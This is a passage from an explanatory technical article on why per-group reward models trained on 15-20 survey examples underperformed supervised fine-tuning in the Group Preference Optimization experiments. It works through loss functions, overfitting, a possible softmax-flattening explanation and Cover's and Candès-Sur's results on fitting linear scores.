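# Overfitting in reward models trained on small group samples, and when supervised fine-tuning does better

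## What does it mean to learn a group's preferences from a few examples?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to match how much a person or group prefers that response. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses, or to train a language model to write responses that people like. Most reward models learn from the pooled judgments of many people, which causes problems when people disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two responses, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. A system that always gives the majority's choice would disappoint 49% of its users every time.

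A per-group reward model learns from a single group's judgments, but any one group usually supplies few of them. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) reported that per-group reward models trained on 15 or 20 examples predicted survey answers less well than language models fine-tuned directly on the groups' answers. They suspected that the reward models had overfit. Judging that explanation requires knowing what each method fits and what counts as one example.

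### A group and its answers

Zhao and colleagues use "group" loosely to mean any collection of agents, and their experiments cover 22 US demographic groups, 14 countries and individual people.

Surveys are a convenient source of group preferences because everyone answers the same questions from the same list of options. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 15 Pew Research Center polls into OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions. One question, from a 2019 poll on privacy, asks how well people feel they understand what companies do with the personal data they collect. Respondents can choose "a great deal", "some", "very little" or "nothing", or refuse to answer. Santurkar and colleagues represent a group's opinion as the share of its members who chose each option, using Pew's weights to correct for sampling bias.

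Suppose 25 members of a group answer the privacy question, and 2 choose "a great deal", 8 "some", 11 "very little" and 4 "nothing". The shares are 8%, 32%, 44% and 16%. For a language model, the question is a prompt and each option is a possible response, so the question yields four prompt-response pairs, each labeled with its share. If the group is one person, the chosen option gets 100% and the others get 0%.

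### Fitting a score

Engineers usually build a reward model by adding a scoring head to a trained language model. The scoring head is a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the adjustable weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also describes generative reward models, which express their judgment as text. The 2023 experiment used a scoring head.

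When the labels are ratings or shares, training minimizes the squared error over the $N$ labelled pairs:

$$L_{\text{SE}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(r_\theta(x_i,y_i)-s_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the label. A model that scores every option of the privacy question 0.25 has an average squared error of 0.0195. The error is zero when the scores equal the shares.

Often the data are comparisons instead: for this prompt, someone prefers response A to response B. The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

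$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_A)-r_\theta(x,y_B)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimizes the average of

$$L_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\bigr)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction brings it down to 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction raises it to 2.13.

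Each survey answer gives three comparisons, because someone who picks "very little" has preferred it to three alternatives, so 25 respondents yield 75 comparisons. Nineteen of these are between "very little" and "some", and "very little" wins 11. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\ln(11/8)$, about 0.32, because $\sigma(0.32)$ is 0.58, or 11 out of 19. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. Comparisons therefore show which options the group likes better, but not whether it likes any of them.

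Once trained, the reward model has two main uses. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The other use is to train the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) to produce high-scoring responses without drifting too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r_\theta(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

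The second term penalizes the distance between the new policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The reward model's mistakes affect both uses. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), another textbook, warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the resulting policy, and optimizing hard for a flawed score can eventually make responses worse, which is called overoptimization.

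### Fitting the language model itself

Two other methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains the language model on comparisons. It starts from the fact that the maximization above has an exact solution: the best policy makes each response's probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

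$$r(x,y)=\beta\bigl[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]+\text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

In a Bradley-Terry comparison both responses answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

and DPO puts it in the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a scoring head's output. A response counts as preferred to the extent that training has made it more probable than it was. Zhong and colleagues caution that implicit rewards of this kind generally do worse than explicit reward models at the reward-modelling task itself.

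Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is simpler still. It needs no comparisons and no rejected responses, only answers:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim P_g(x)}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

$P_g(x)$ is the group's distribution of answers to question $x$. Zhao and colleagues sampled answers from this distribution and trained the model to make them more probable. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the words of the prompt so that the model learns only to produce responses. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, call this objective by its older name, behaviour cloning, in which the learner copies recorded behaviour without estimating a reward.

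On the privacy question, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the four options has an SFT loss of 1.39. If it puts 97% on the most popular answer and 1% on each of the others, the loss is 2.59. The loss is lowest, at 1.22, when the model's probability for each answer equals the share of the group that chose it.

DPO has a different target. The table shows this for the invented group by calculating the result of a perfect fit to the 25 answers, assuming for DPO that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that the starting model assigned equal probability to all four options.

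| Answer | Group's share | Score from squared error | Bradley-Terry score ("a great deal" set to 0) | Probability after SFT | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 8% | 0.08 | 0 | 8% | under 0.01% |
| Some | 32% | 0.32 | 1.39 | 32% | 4% |
| Very little | 44% | 0.44 | 1.70 | 44% | 96% |
| Nothing | 16% | 0.16 | 0.69 | 16% | under 0.01% |

SFT reproduces the group's spread of opinion, while DPO with a small $\beta$ concentrates on the favourite. With $\beta = 1$, DPO would reproduce the shares too. Training a policy against a perfect Bradley-Terry reward model leads to the same 96%, since DPO solves the same maximization. SFT's objective therefore matches a test of how well a model predicts a group's shares, while DPO's is closer to the task of a chatbot that has to give one well-liked answer.

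### Training error, test error and overfitting

All of these losses measure training error, the error on examples the model has already seen. The model's usefulness depends on its test error, the error on new examples, which can be high even when training error is low. A model overfits when it fits the training examples, including their noise and chance patterns, so closely that its predictions on new examples get worse.

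Suppose that exactly half of the whole group would give a "don't understand" sort of answer to each of five questions from the privacy poll. The poll reached only 25 of them, and their shares were 60% (the 15 who said "very little" or "nothing" above), 40%, 48%, 36% and 64%. One predictor memorizes these five shares and, for any new question, copies the share of the most similar stored question. Another predicts the average, 49.6%, for every question.

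On the five training questions, the memorizer's error is zero and the averager's typical (root-mean-square) error is 10.9 points. On five new questions, each resembling a different old one and again with a true share of 50%, the memorizer's typical error is 10.9 points and the averager's is 0.4. The memorizer does worse because it learned the chance variation that came from which 25 people happened to pick up the phone.

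A simpler model is not always more accurate. If the true shares had been 20% on some questions and 80% on others, the averager would have missed by about 30 points on every question, which is underfitting. A language model with a scoring head is very flexible, so it needs enough data to tell real differences between questions from accidental ones. Even with large datasets, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to train a reward model for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

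### Three counts that all go by "sample size"

The 25 respondents produced 75 comparisons about one question. Researchers could report any of these three numbers as the sample size, and each limits a different kind of error.

**People asked per group.** This number controls how accurately the labels describe the group. If a share $p$ of the group holds a view and $n$ randomly chosen members answer, the standard error of the measured share is

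$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true share is 50%, the standard error with 25 respondents is $\sqrt{0.25/25}=0.10$, or 10 points, so a measured share anywhere from about 30% to 70% would be unsurprising. The standard error falls to 5 points with 100 respondents and to 1 point with 2,500. The privacy poll had 4,272 respondents, but a minority that made up 1% of them would have only about 43 members, and the standard error for a 50% share within that group would be nearly 8 points.

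Surveying more respondents reduces sampling error, but it does not remove disagreement within the group. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that variation among human labels need not be removable noise. If the group really is split between "some" and "very little", the model should learn that split.

Training on too few different questions causes errors when the model generalizes to questions outside the training data. Suppose 2,500 people answer the privacy question. The label is then accurate to within a point, but the model still has evidence about only one topic, and none about how the group feels about gun laws or the news media. Only more questions can show which features of a response the group cares about. Zhao and colleagues' experiment was limited by its number of questions, because the 15 or 20 examples are survey items and each label already averages the answers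 of all the group members Pew polled.

**Comparisons per person.** Asking one person for more judgments reduces the error about that person, which comes from wavering, carelessness and the luck of which pairs came up. It does much less for the error about the group. Suppose members of a group prefer the more cautious of two responses half the time on average, but differ in how often they do so. With $m$ people and $n$ comparisons each, the standard error of the group's average is

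$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n}+B\right)}$$

where $W$ is the average variance within a person's own answers and $B$ the variance between people. Let $W$ be 0.20 and $B$ 0.05. Ten people who make 20 comparisons each leave an error of 7.7 points. If the same ten went on forever, the error would only fall to 7.1 points. Spread the original 200 comparisons over 200 people, one each, and it drops to 3.5.

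Barreto and colleagues proved a general result with the same structure. Their bound on the gap between a reward model's training error and its error across the whole population shrinks towards zero as the number of raters, $m$, grows, but levels off at a constant if only the number of examples per rater, $n$, grows. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest with one example per rater. This result applies to predictions about people in general, including those who supplied no data. It doesn't help with a reward model of one known person, where $m$ is 1 and the only options are more comparisons and more varied questions. Their set-up also draws a new prompt for each comparison, so raising $n$ adds questions too, whereas in a survey the number of examples per rater and the number of questions can vary separately.

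The best way to divide a budget also depends on its purpose. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) studied how to compare two AI systems reproducibly and found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item on fewer items could work better than collecting fewer responses on more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for how each rater behaves across items raised the best number of raters per item further, from 40 to 100 in one analysis of DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. Both results concern evaluation, where the items are given and the task is to measure them well. A reward model has to predict answers to questions that nobody in the group has answered yet, and for that a hundred opinions on one question are much less useful than opinions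 on many questions.

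## Which experiment found that reward models lose to supervised fine-tuning on 15 to 20 examples?

Zhao and colleagues got this result when they compared their own method, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), with seven others. GPO is a small module that learns from many groups how to predict a new group's preferences from a few examples. The seven other methods included a per-group reward model and per-group supervised fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues wrote only a few sentences comparing the two. Most of the evidence about why the reward model lost is in the details of the experiment's set-up.

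### The surveys and the alignment score

Zhao and colleagues took 500 questions on which US groups often disagree from OpinionQA, along with 22 groups defined by region, education, gender, ideology, income, party, race or religion. The groups overlap, so a conservative Protestant man from the South belongs to four of them. Their second dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, draws on Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. It has 2,554 questions and covers 138 countries, of which they kept 14 to save computing time.

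Each method had to predict what share of a group chose each answer to questions outside its training set. OpinionQA's answers mostly have a natural order, from "a great deal" down to "not at all", so a prediction that misses by one step should cost less than one that misses by three. The alignment score for that dataset takes the order into account:

$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left[1-\frac{W_q}{N_q-1}\right],\qquad W_q=\sum_{k=1}^{N_q-1}\bigl|F_q(k)-\hat F_q(k)\bigr|$$

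$Q$ is the set of test questions, and $N_q$ is the number of options for question $q$, not counting refusal. $F_q(k)$ is the share of the group that chose one of the first $k$ options, and $\hat F_q(k)$ is the predicted share. $W_q$ is the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total of probability multiplied by steps moved that turns the predicted distribution into the actual one. A perfect prediction scores 1.

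The invented group from the privacy question had shares of 8%, 32%, 44% and 16%. A guess of 25% for every option misses the running totals by 17, 10 and 9 points, or 0.36 altogether. Dividing by 3 gives 0.12, so the guess scores 0.88 without any knowledge of the group. A prediction that everyone chooses "very little", the group's most common answer, scores only 0.79. High scores on this scale are therefore less impressive than they look, and confident predictions are risky.

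GlobalOpinionQA's options often have no order. There the score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance,

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(\hat P\,\|\,M)}$$

where $P$ is the true distribution, $\hat P$ the prediction and $M$ the average of the two. Scores on the two datasets are not comparable.

### The models and the examples

Zhao and colleagues used two base models, both small and old by current standards. Alpaca-7B is Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-response pairs. Llama2-13B-chat is a later Meta model fine-tuned on over a million human preferences for helpfulness and safety.

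Four of the seven baselines involve no training:

- A uniform guess gives every option the same share.
- The base model's default answer comes from its own probabilities for the options.
- A steered model gets a prompt that names the group, for instance by telling it to answer as someone who lives in the Northeast. Zhao and colleagues tried three styles of prompt and reported the best.
- A few-shot prompt leaves the group unnamed and lists questions together with the percentages of the group that chose each answer.

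Zhao and colleagues used 15 questions for Alpaca and 20 for Llama2 because the few-shot prompts had to fit in each model's context window. They gave the same number to the methods that involve training so that the comparison would be fair. They did not base these numbers on how much data a reward model needs.

An example here is a whole question with its distribution of answers, so with four options per question, 15 examples amount to 60 question-option pairs. The paper's notation for the reward model would also allow an example to be a single question paired with one option, in which case 15 examples would cover only about four questions. But the few-shot prompt lists complete questions, and the instructions for the released code (*Group Preference Optimization (GPO)*, Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) include a setting called "eval_n_ctx_qs", which evidently refers to a number of context questions.

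### How the two methods learned from the same questions

For SFT, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly drew a question at random from the group's 15 or 20 and sampled an answer from the group's distribution for that question. This sampling can produce unlimited training examples, but they contain no information about questions outside the original 15 or 20. A language model's predicted shares for a new question are its next-token probabilities for the answer options, rescaled to sum to 1.

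The reward model, the same base model with a new scoring head, learned the shares of the question-option pairs by squared error. To predict the answers to a new question, Zhao and colleagues scored each option and then applied a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of option $i$.

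This reward model is unusual because it learned from survey shares instead of comparisons, and because nobody used it to select a chatbot's responses or to train a policy. The experiment compared two ways of predicting survey percentages, a task that suits SFT's objective well.

Both methods adjusted the base model through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, built from two thin matrices:

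$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. Zhao and colleagues set $r$ to 12 and $\alpha$ to 32. In a model of Alpaca's size, a typical weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 98,304, or 0.6% as many. LoRA saves a great deal of memory, which let Zhao and colleagues train everything on a single graphics card.

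The model is still complex relative to 15 questions, however. If training corrected two matrices in each of Alpaca's 32 layers, a common default, it could adjust about 6.3 million numbers to fit 60 labels.

### GPO and in-context fine-tuning

The remaining baseline, in-context fine-tuning, trains the language model on other groups. Each training prompt contains a few questions with a group's answer percentages, followed by a new question, and the model learns to give an answer drawn from that group's distribution. For a new group, its examples go into the prompt and the model's weights don't change.

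GPO takes the same approach with a much smaller model. It passes each question-option pair through the base language model and averages the internal representations of all the tokens to get one vector per pair, called an embedding. GPO uses the base model only for this step, then feeds a set of embeddings to a separate six-layer transformer. For the context examples, it joins each embedding to the group's share for that option. For the targets, which are the options whose shares GPO has to predict, it uses a zero instead of the share.

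Ordinary language models use positional encodings to keep track of word order. Zhao and colleagues left these out because the order of a group's survey answers carries no information about the group. They also restricted attention so that context examples attend to one another, while each target attends only to the context examples. As a result, shuffling the context examples or adding more target questions doesn't change a prediction.

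During training, the algorithm repeatedly picks a group, splits its questions at random into context and targets, and adjusts the transformer to make the true target shares more probable. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of context points between 10 and 100 so that the module would work with different amounts of data. After training, the module takes the 15 or 20 examples from a new group as context and makes predictions without further training.

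Zhao and colleagues tested several of these choices separately. With Alpaca on OpinionQA, averaging the embeddings of all tokens gave an alignment score of 0.946, against 0.903 for using only the last token's embedding. A standard transformer with positional encodings scored between 0.772 and 0.782, apparently on GlobalOpinionQA, where GPO scored between 0.798 and 0.820. Giving GPO a label for the group lowered its score from 0.946 to 0.926. They suspect that the module, unlike a language model, lacks the world knowledge to use a label such as "Hindu".

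GPO and in-context fine-tuning had information that the per-group methods lacked. Zhao and colleagues trained them on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups (roughly 9, 13 or 18 groups for OpinionQA) and tested them on the rest. Because the groups overlap, some of the people whose answers represent a test group also contributed to the training groups. The comparison between SFT and the reward model is even in this respect, since both used only the target group's 15 or 20 questions.

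### The ranking

On OpinionQA, per-group SFT did better than both the reward model and the prompting methods. GPO came first with both base models, and in-context fine-tuning came second. With Alpaca, GPO's score rose from 0.920 to 0.926 to 0.946 as the share of groups in training increased. Its average lead over in-context fine-tuning, across both base models and all three splits, was 7.1%.

Few-shot prompting scored well below the base model given no examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because lists of survey percentages look unlike the models' training text. Llama2-13B-chat also scored below a uniform guess, which they attribute to safety training that may have pushed it towards the least harmful option.

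One example in the paper shows how a model can do worse than guessing. A survey question asks how worried people are about climate change, with four options from very worried to not at all worried. Among people who didn't finish high school, the shares were 39.9%, 32.0%, 23.0% and 5.2%, in that order. Llama2, prompted to answer as a member of that group, put 92.3% on the third option, "not too worried". Applying the alignment formula to these percentages gives Llama2 a score of about 0.65, while a uniform guess would score 0.81.

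The reward model also lost to SFT on GlobalOpinionQA. GPO did best there, with an average lead of 8.4% over the second-best method. In-context fine-tuning came second with Llama2 but third with Alpaca, so by elimination per-group SFT was probably second with Alpaca. If so, fine-tuning Alpaca directly on fifteen questions from a single country worked better than in-context fine-tuning, which trained it on several other countries.

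Zhao and colleagues found that the reward model did worse than supervised fine-tuning on both datasets, which makes a fluke less likely. They don't state by how much, though. They give exact scores only for GPO and its variants, and show the other methods as bars in a chart, averaged over three random seeds. That makes the size of the loss and its practical importance harder to judge.

A further test used Llama2 as the base model and varied the number of context examples for one country, Nigeria, up to about 200. GPO improved with fewer than 10 examples. Few-shot prompting gained at first and then levelled off. SFT and the reward model both improved gradually, and Zhao and colleagues called their sample efficiency "modest". Fine-tuning has since done well with much more data. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on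 3,362 questions and 70,000 subpopulation-response pairs, and reduced the gap between predicted and human answers by up to 46% compared with baselines.

Finally, Zhao and colleagues tried to predict individuals' answers. They picked 100 participants from each of 15 surveys, with 30 answers per person, and used 12 as context and 18 as the test. Each person chooses only one option, so instead of the alignment score they measured how often the top prediction matched the person's answer. GPO did best across the 15 topics. Training a separate model for each of more than a thousand people would have taken too long, so they tested SFT and the reward model only on the survey about guns, and they don't compare the two when discussing the results.

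### Did the reward model overfit?

Zhao and colleagues explain the outcome in one sentence, saying it "may suggest a risk of overfitting" when the sample is small. That guess is reasonable given the millions of parameters and about 60 labels, but the paper contains no direct evidence for it.

The reward model's training error would be the most useful evidence, because it is low when a model has overfit and high when it has barely learned anything. Zhao and colleagues report only performance on new questions, which is poor in both cases.

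The reward model may have been undertrained, given some of the training settings. Each of its updates used 32 examples (batches of 4, accumulated 8 times). If an example was one question-option pair, 60 pairs allowed about two updates per pass through the data, and the number of passes isn't in the paper. SFT used 8 examples per update and could draw new ones throughout training. Zhao and colleagues tried three learning rates and used one for all the baselines with a given base model, 0.0001 for Alpaca and 0.00002 for Llama2. A scoring head trained from scratch may need larger steps, or more of them, than a language model that can already answer multiple-choice questions.

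If the reward model did overfit, sampling error in the labels is unlikely to be the cause for large groups such as men or Democrats, though the labels for Hindus are noisier. Even with perfectly accurate labels, the model would have only 15 questions to learn from, and the strongly worded options might by chance have been popular in most of them. The model could then learn to give high scores to strong wording and fail on a new question.

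SFT learned from the same 15 questions, though, so the shortage of questions can't by itself explain why the reward model did worse. The reward model must have been more sensitive to the shortage, and its new scoring head is an obvious possible cause.

Early stopping makes overfitting a little less likely. Zhao and colleagues decided when to stop training each method by monitoring its alignment score on validation data, which is kept out of training. Overfitting shows up as a falling validation score, so this should limit it. How well it worked depends on where the validation data came from, which they don't say. If the target group answered extra questions, each method benefited from more than 15 or 20 examples, and serious overfitting is unlikely. If the researchers set aside a few of the 15 examples, the reward model trained on even fewer, and a score based on three or four questions would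 be too erratic to show reliably when to stop. If they used other groups' answers, training stopped at a point that suited those groups but not necessarily the target group.

### The softmax may have flattened good predictions

Another explanation involves no failure of learning. The reward model learned to output shares, which lie between 0 and 1, but the softmax treated them as logarithms of shares. If the scores were $\log 0.70$, $\log 0.20$ and so on, the softmax would return exactly 70%, 20% and the rest, but it returns a much flatter distribution when given the shares themselves.

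Suppose the true shares on a question are 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%, and a perfect reward model gives scores of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. The exponentials of these scores are 2.01, 1.22, 1.07 and 1.03, which sum to 5.34. Dividing each by the sum gives predictions of 38%, 23%, 20% and 19%. The perfect reward model therefore gets an alignment score of 0.74, while a uniform guess would get 0.64. Zhao and colleagues don't make this calculation or discuss the effect, but it follows from their formulas.

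The loss depends on how lopsided opinion is. The table shows the same calculation for the invented group's answers about privacy and the real answers of US Hindus about climate change.

| Question | True shares | Perfect scores after the softmax | Alignment score | Score of a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, lopsided | 70%, 20%, 7%, 3% | 38%, 23%, 20%, 19% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Privacy, invented group | 8%, 32%, 44%, 16% | 21%, 27%, 30%, 23% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
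| Climate change, US Hindus | 66%, 26%, 4%, 5% | 36%, 24%, 20%, 20% | 0.75 | 0.66 |

In all three cases, the flattening removes most of the difference between a perfect reward model and an uninformative one. SFT avoids this problem because it adjusts the same probabilities that the test measures.

Dividing each score by the sum of the scores would recover the true shares exactly. Dividing the scores by 0.25 before the softmax would raise the 0.74 in the first row to 0.96. It is unclear whether Zhao and colleagues rescaled the scores at all. They describe training by squared error, followed by a softmax on the predictions for new questions, with no rescaling in between. The instructions for their code don't mention rescaling either, and they list a configuration file for the reward model but give no command for running it.

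GPO's predictions can't have gone through the same steps. With four scores between 0 and 1, the largest share that a plain softmax can produce is $e/(e+3)$, or 47.5%. In the published version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues show GPO predicting that 77.1% of Hindus are very worried about climate change and 4.1% not at all worried. A softmax produces that ratio only if the two outputs differ by 2.9, so GPO's outputs must have been on another scale, perhaps because the softmax was already in place during training and the module learned to compensate for it. The reward model may also have been trained with the softmax in place, in which case this explanation of its poor result fails.

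Flattening is therefore only a possible explanation, but it would produce different results from overfitting. A flattened reward model would score slightly above a uniform guess on almost any set of questions, and extra examples would improve it only up to a ceiling. An overfit reward model should keep closing the gap with SFT as the number of questions grows. The description of the Nigerian curves, that both methods improved gradually, is consistent with either explanation.

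The test on individuals is more promising because accuracy depends only on which option ranks first, and a softmax never changes that. If flattening was the only problem, the reward model should have done as well as SFT on the gun survey. But that comparison covers one topic and uses labels from individuals instead of group averages, so it couldn't settle what happened with the 22 groups. A rerun of the original experiment could settle it if it divided the scores by their sum and reported the error on the training questions alongside the error on new ones.

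## Why does a reward model fitted to a few dozen examples fail on new questions?

A reward model has far more adjustable weights than there are labelled examples from a small group, so many settings of the weights match the examples perfectly. Most of those settings predict badly on new examples. A frozen language model with a trainable scoring head is the simplest case that shows this.

### Fitting any labels at all

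The language model turns a prompt $x$ and response $y$ into an embedding $\phi(x,y)$, a list of $d$ numbers. In a model of Alpaca-7B's size, $d$ is 4,096. A linear scoring head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r_w(x,y)=w\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

A comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores. This difference is $w\cdot z$, where $z=\phi(x,y_A)-\phi(x,y_B)$ is the difference between the two embeddings. Let the label $s$ be $+1$ if the person preferred A and $-1$ if they preferred B. The head ranks the pair correctly when $s\,(w\cdot z)$ is positive.

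Suppose a group supplies $n$ comparisons, with $n$ no larger than $d$, and no difference vector is a linear combination of the others. Then the $n$ equations $w\cdot z_i=s_i$ have a solution for any set of labels, even labels chosen by coin toss, and that solution matches the label on every training pair. Perfect accuracy on 20 training comparisons is therefore no evidence that the head has learned anything about the group.

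The same argument applies when the labels are survey shares. The scoring head in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had 4,096 weights, enough to match its about 60 labels exactly without changing the underlying language model.

### Cover's count

Once $n$ exceeds $d$, some labellings become impossible to fit. Thomas Cover worked out how many remain in 1965. His formula, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) writes out in full, gives the number of labellings that a linear score can reproduce:

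$$C(n,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

It assumes that the vectors are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are $2^n$ possible labellings in all.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's proof, which adds one vector at a time. Any labelling that the score could already fit extends to the new vector in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some weight vector that fits the old labels is perpendicular to the new vector, because a tiny tilt then gives the new vector either sign. The perpendicular weight vectors have one dimension fewer to move in, so there are $C(n,d-1)$ labellings of this kind, and

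$$C(n+1,d)=C(n,d)+C(n,d-1)$$

In two dimensions, a linear score can fit all 4 labellings of two vectors, 6 of the 8 labellings of three, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four.

The fraction $C(n,d)/2^n$ equals the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ coin tosses. It is 1 up to $n=d$ and one half at $n=2d$. For $d=10$, it is 91% at 15 comparisons, 50% at 20 and 3% at 30. The drop becomes steeper as $d$ grows, and *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that it approaches a step function. For $d=4{,}096$, the fraction falls from about 98% at 8,000 comparisons to about 1% at 8,400. A head of that size could therefore memorize thousands of random preferences.

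Real comparisons aren't always in general position. If several people judge the same pair and disagree, as the invented group did over "some" and "very little", the same difference vector gets both labels and no scores can agree with everyone. The head can still reproduce the 11-to-8 split exactly, including any sampling error in it.

### Scores that grow without limit

If a weight vector ranks every training pair correctly, doubling it keeps the same rankings and lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. Raising the score gap in a pair from 1 to 10 lowers that pair's loss from 0.31 to 0.00005. The loss never reaches zero at any finite weights, so training keeps enlarging the scores until something stops it.

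Statisticians say in this case that the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, worked out when this happens if the labels follow a real preference instead of coin tosses. They assume Gaussian features and let $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. Comparisons need no intercept, and in that case a finite estimate exists, with probability approaching 1, when $d/n$ is below

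$$h(\gamma)=\min_t\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(tV-Z)_+^2\bigr]$$

When $d/n$ is above $h(\gamma)$, the probability approaches 0. $\gamma$ is the standard deviation of the true score gaps, so a large $\gamma$ means people choose consistently. $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. $V$ is a second standard normal variable $X$ multiplied by a random label, which is $+1$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma X)$ and $-1$ otherwise.

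With $\gamma=0$ the choices are random, the minimum is one half, and the boundary is Cover's $n=2d$. More consistent choices make the problem worse by raising this boundary, because labels that nearly follow a linear rule are easier for some linear score to fit perfectly. At $\gamma=2$ people pick the response with the higher true score about 78% of the time, and the formula gives $h\approx0.34$, or about 2.9 comparisons per dimension. For $d=4{,}096$ that is nearly 12,000 comparisons.

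Candès and Sur ran simulations with 4,000 examples, and the results closely matched the predicted boundary. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a broader family of features and models. Crossing the boundary makes the best-fitting scores finite, but they may still be inaccurate.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, below the boundary, gradient descent produces weights of approximately $\hat w\log t$ after $t$ steps, where $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1 in the right direction. The ranking of new pairs therefore settles while the scores keep growing slowly. A million steps produce weights only about twice as large as a thousand steps do.

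This is why loss can show overfitting when accuracy does not. If a head ranks 70% of new pairs correctly and its scores grow tenfold, it still ranks 70% correctly, but its loss on the other pairs rises sharply. A gap of 1 in the wrong direction gives a loss of 1.3, and a gap of 10 gives a loss of 10. Larger scores do no harm in best-of-n selection, which uses only their order. They do change predicted probabilities, and when training a policy they weaken the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

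Stopping training early or adding a penalty such as $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss keeps the scores finite. But unbounded scores can't explain the 2023 result, because Zhao and colleagues trained on shares with squared error. If the label is 0.44, a score of 5 gives a large error, so the best-fitting weights are finite.

### Repeated passes over the data

In ordinary reward modelling, the number of passes through the data controls how far apart the scores move. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) explain why one pass often works better than several. Their example has three responses with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once.

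Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response beats the third in that single comparison with probability 0.73. Full training then pushes the winner's lead in score towards infinity. In the 27% of cases where the third response wins, a policy trained on the scores would choose it every time.

A single gradient step from equal scores is much safer. Zhu and colleagues show that it moves each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. The first response would typically win about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second, so its wins would exceed its losses by about 460 even if it lost to the third, compared with 1 for the third response. One step therefore changes a rarely seen response's score only slightly, whereas training to convergence changes it as much as fitting the data requires.

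Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as well as the model. After each pass, it moves every label $y$ part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

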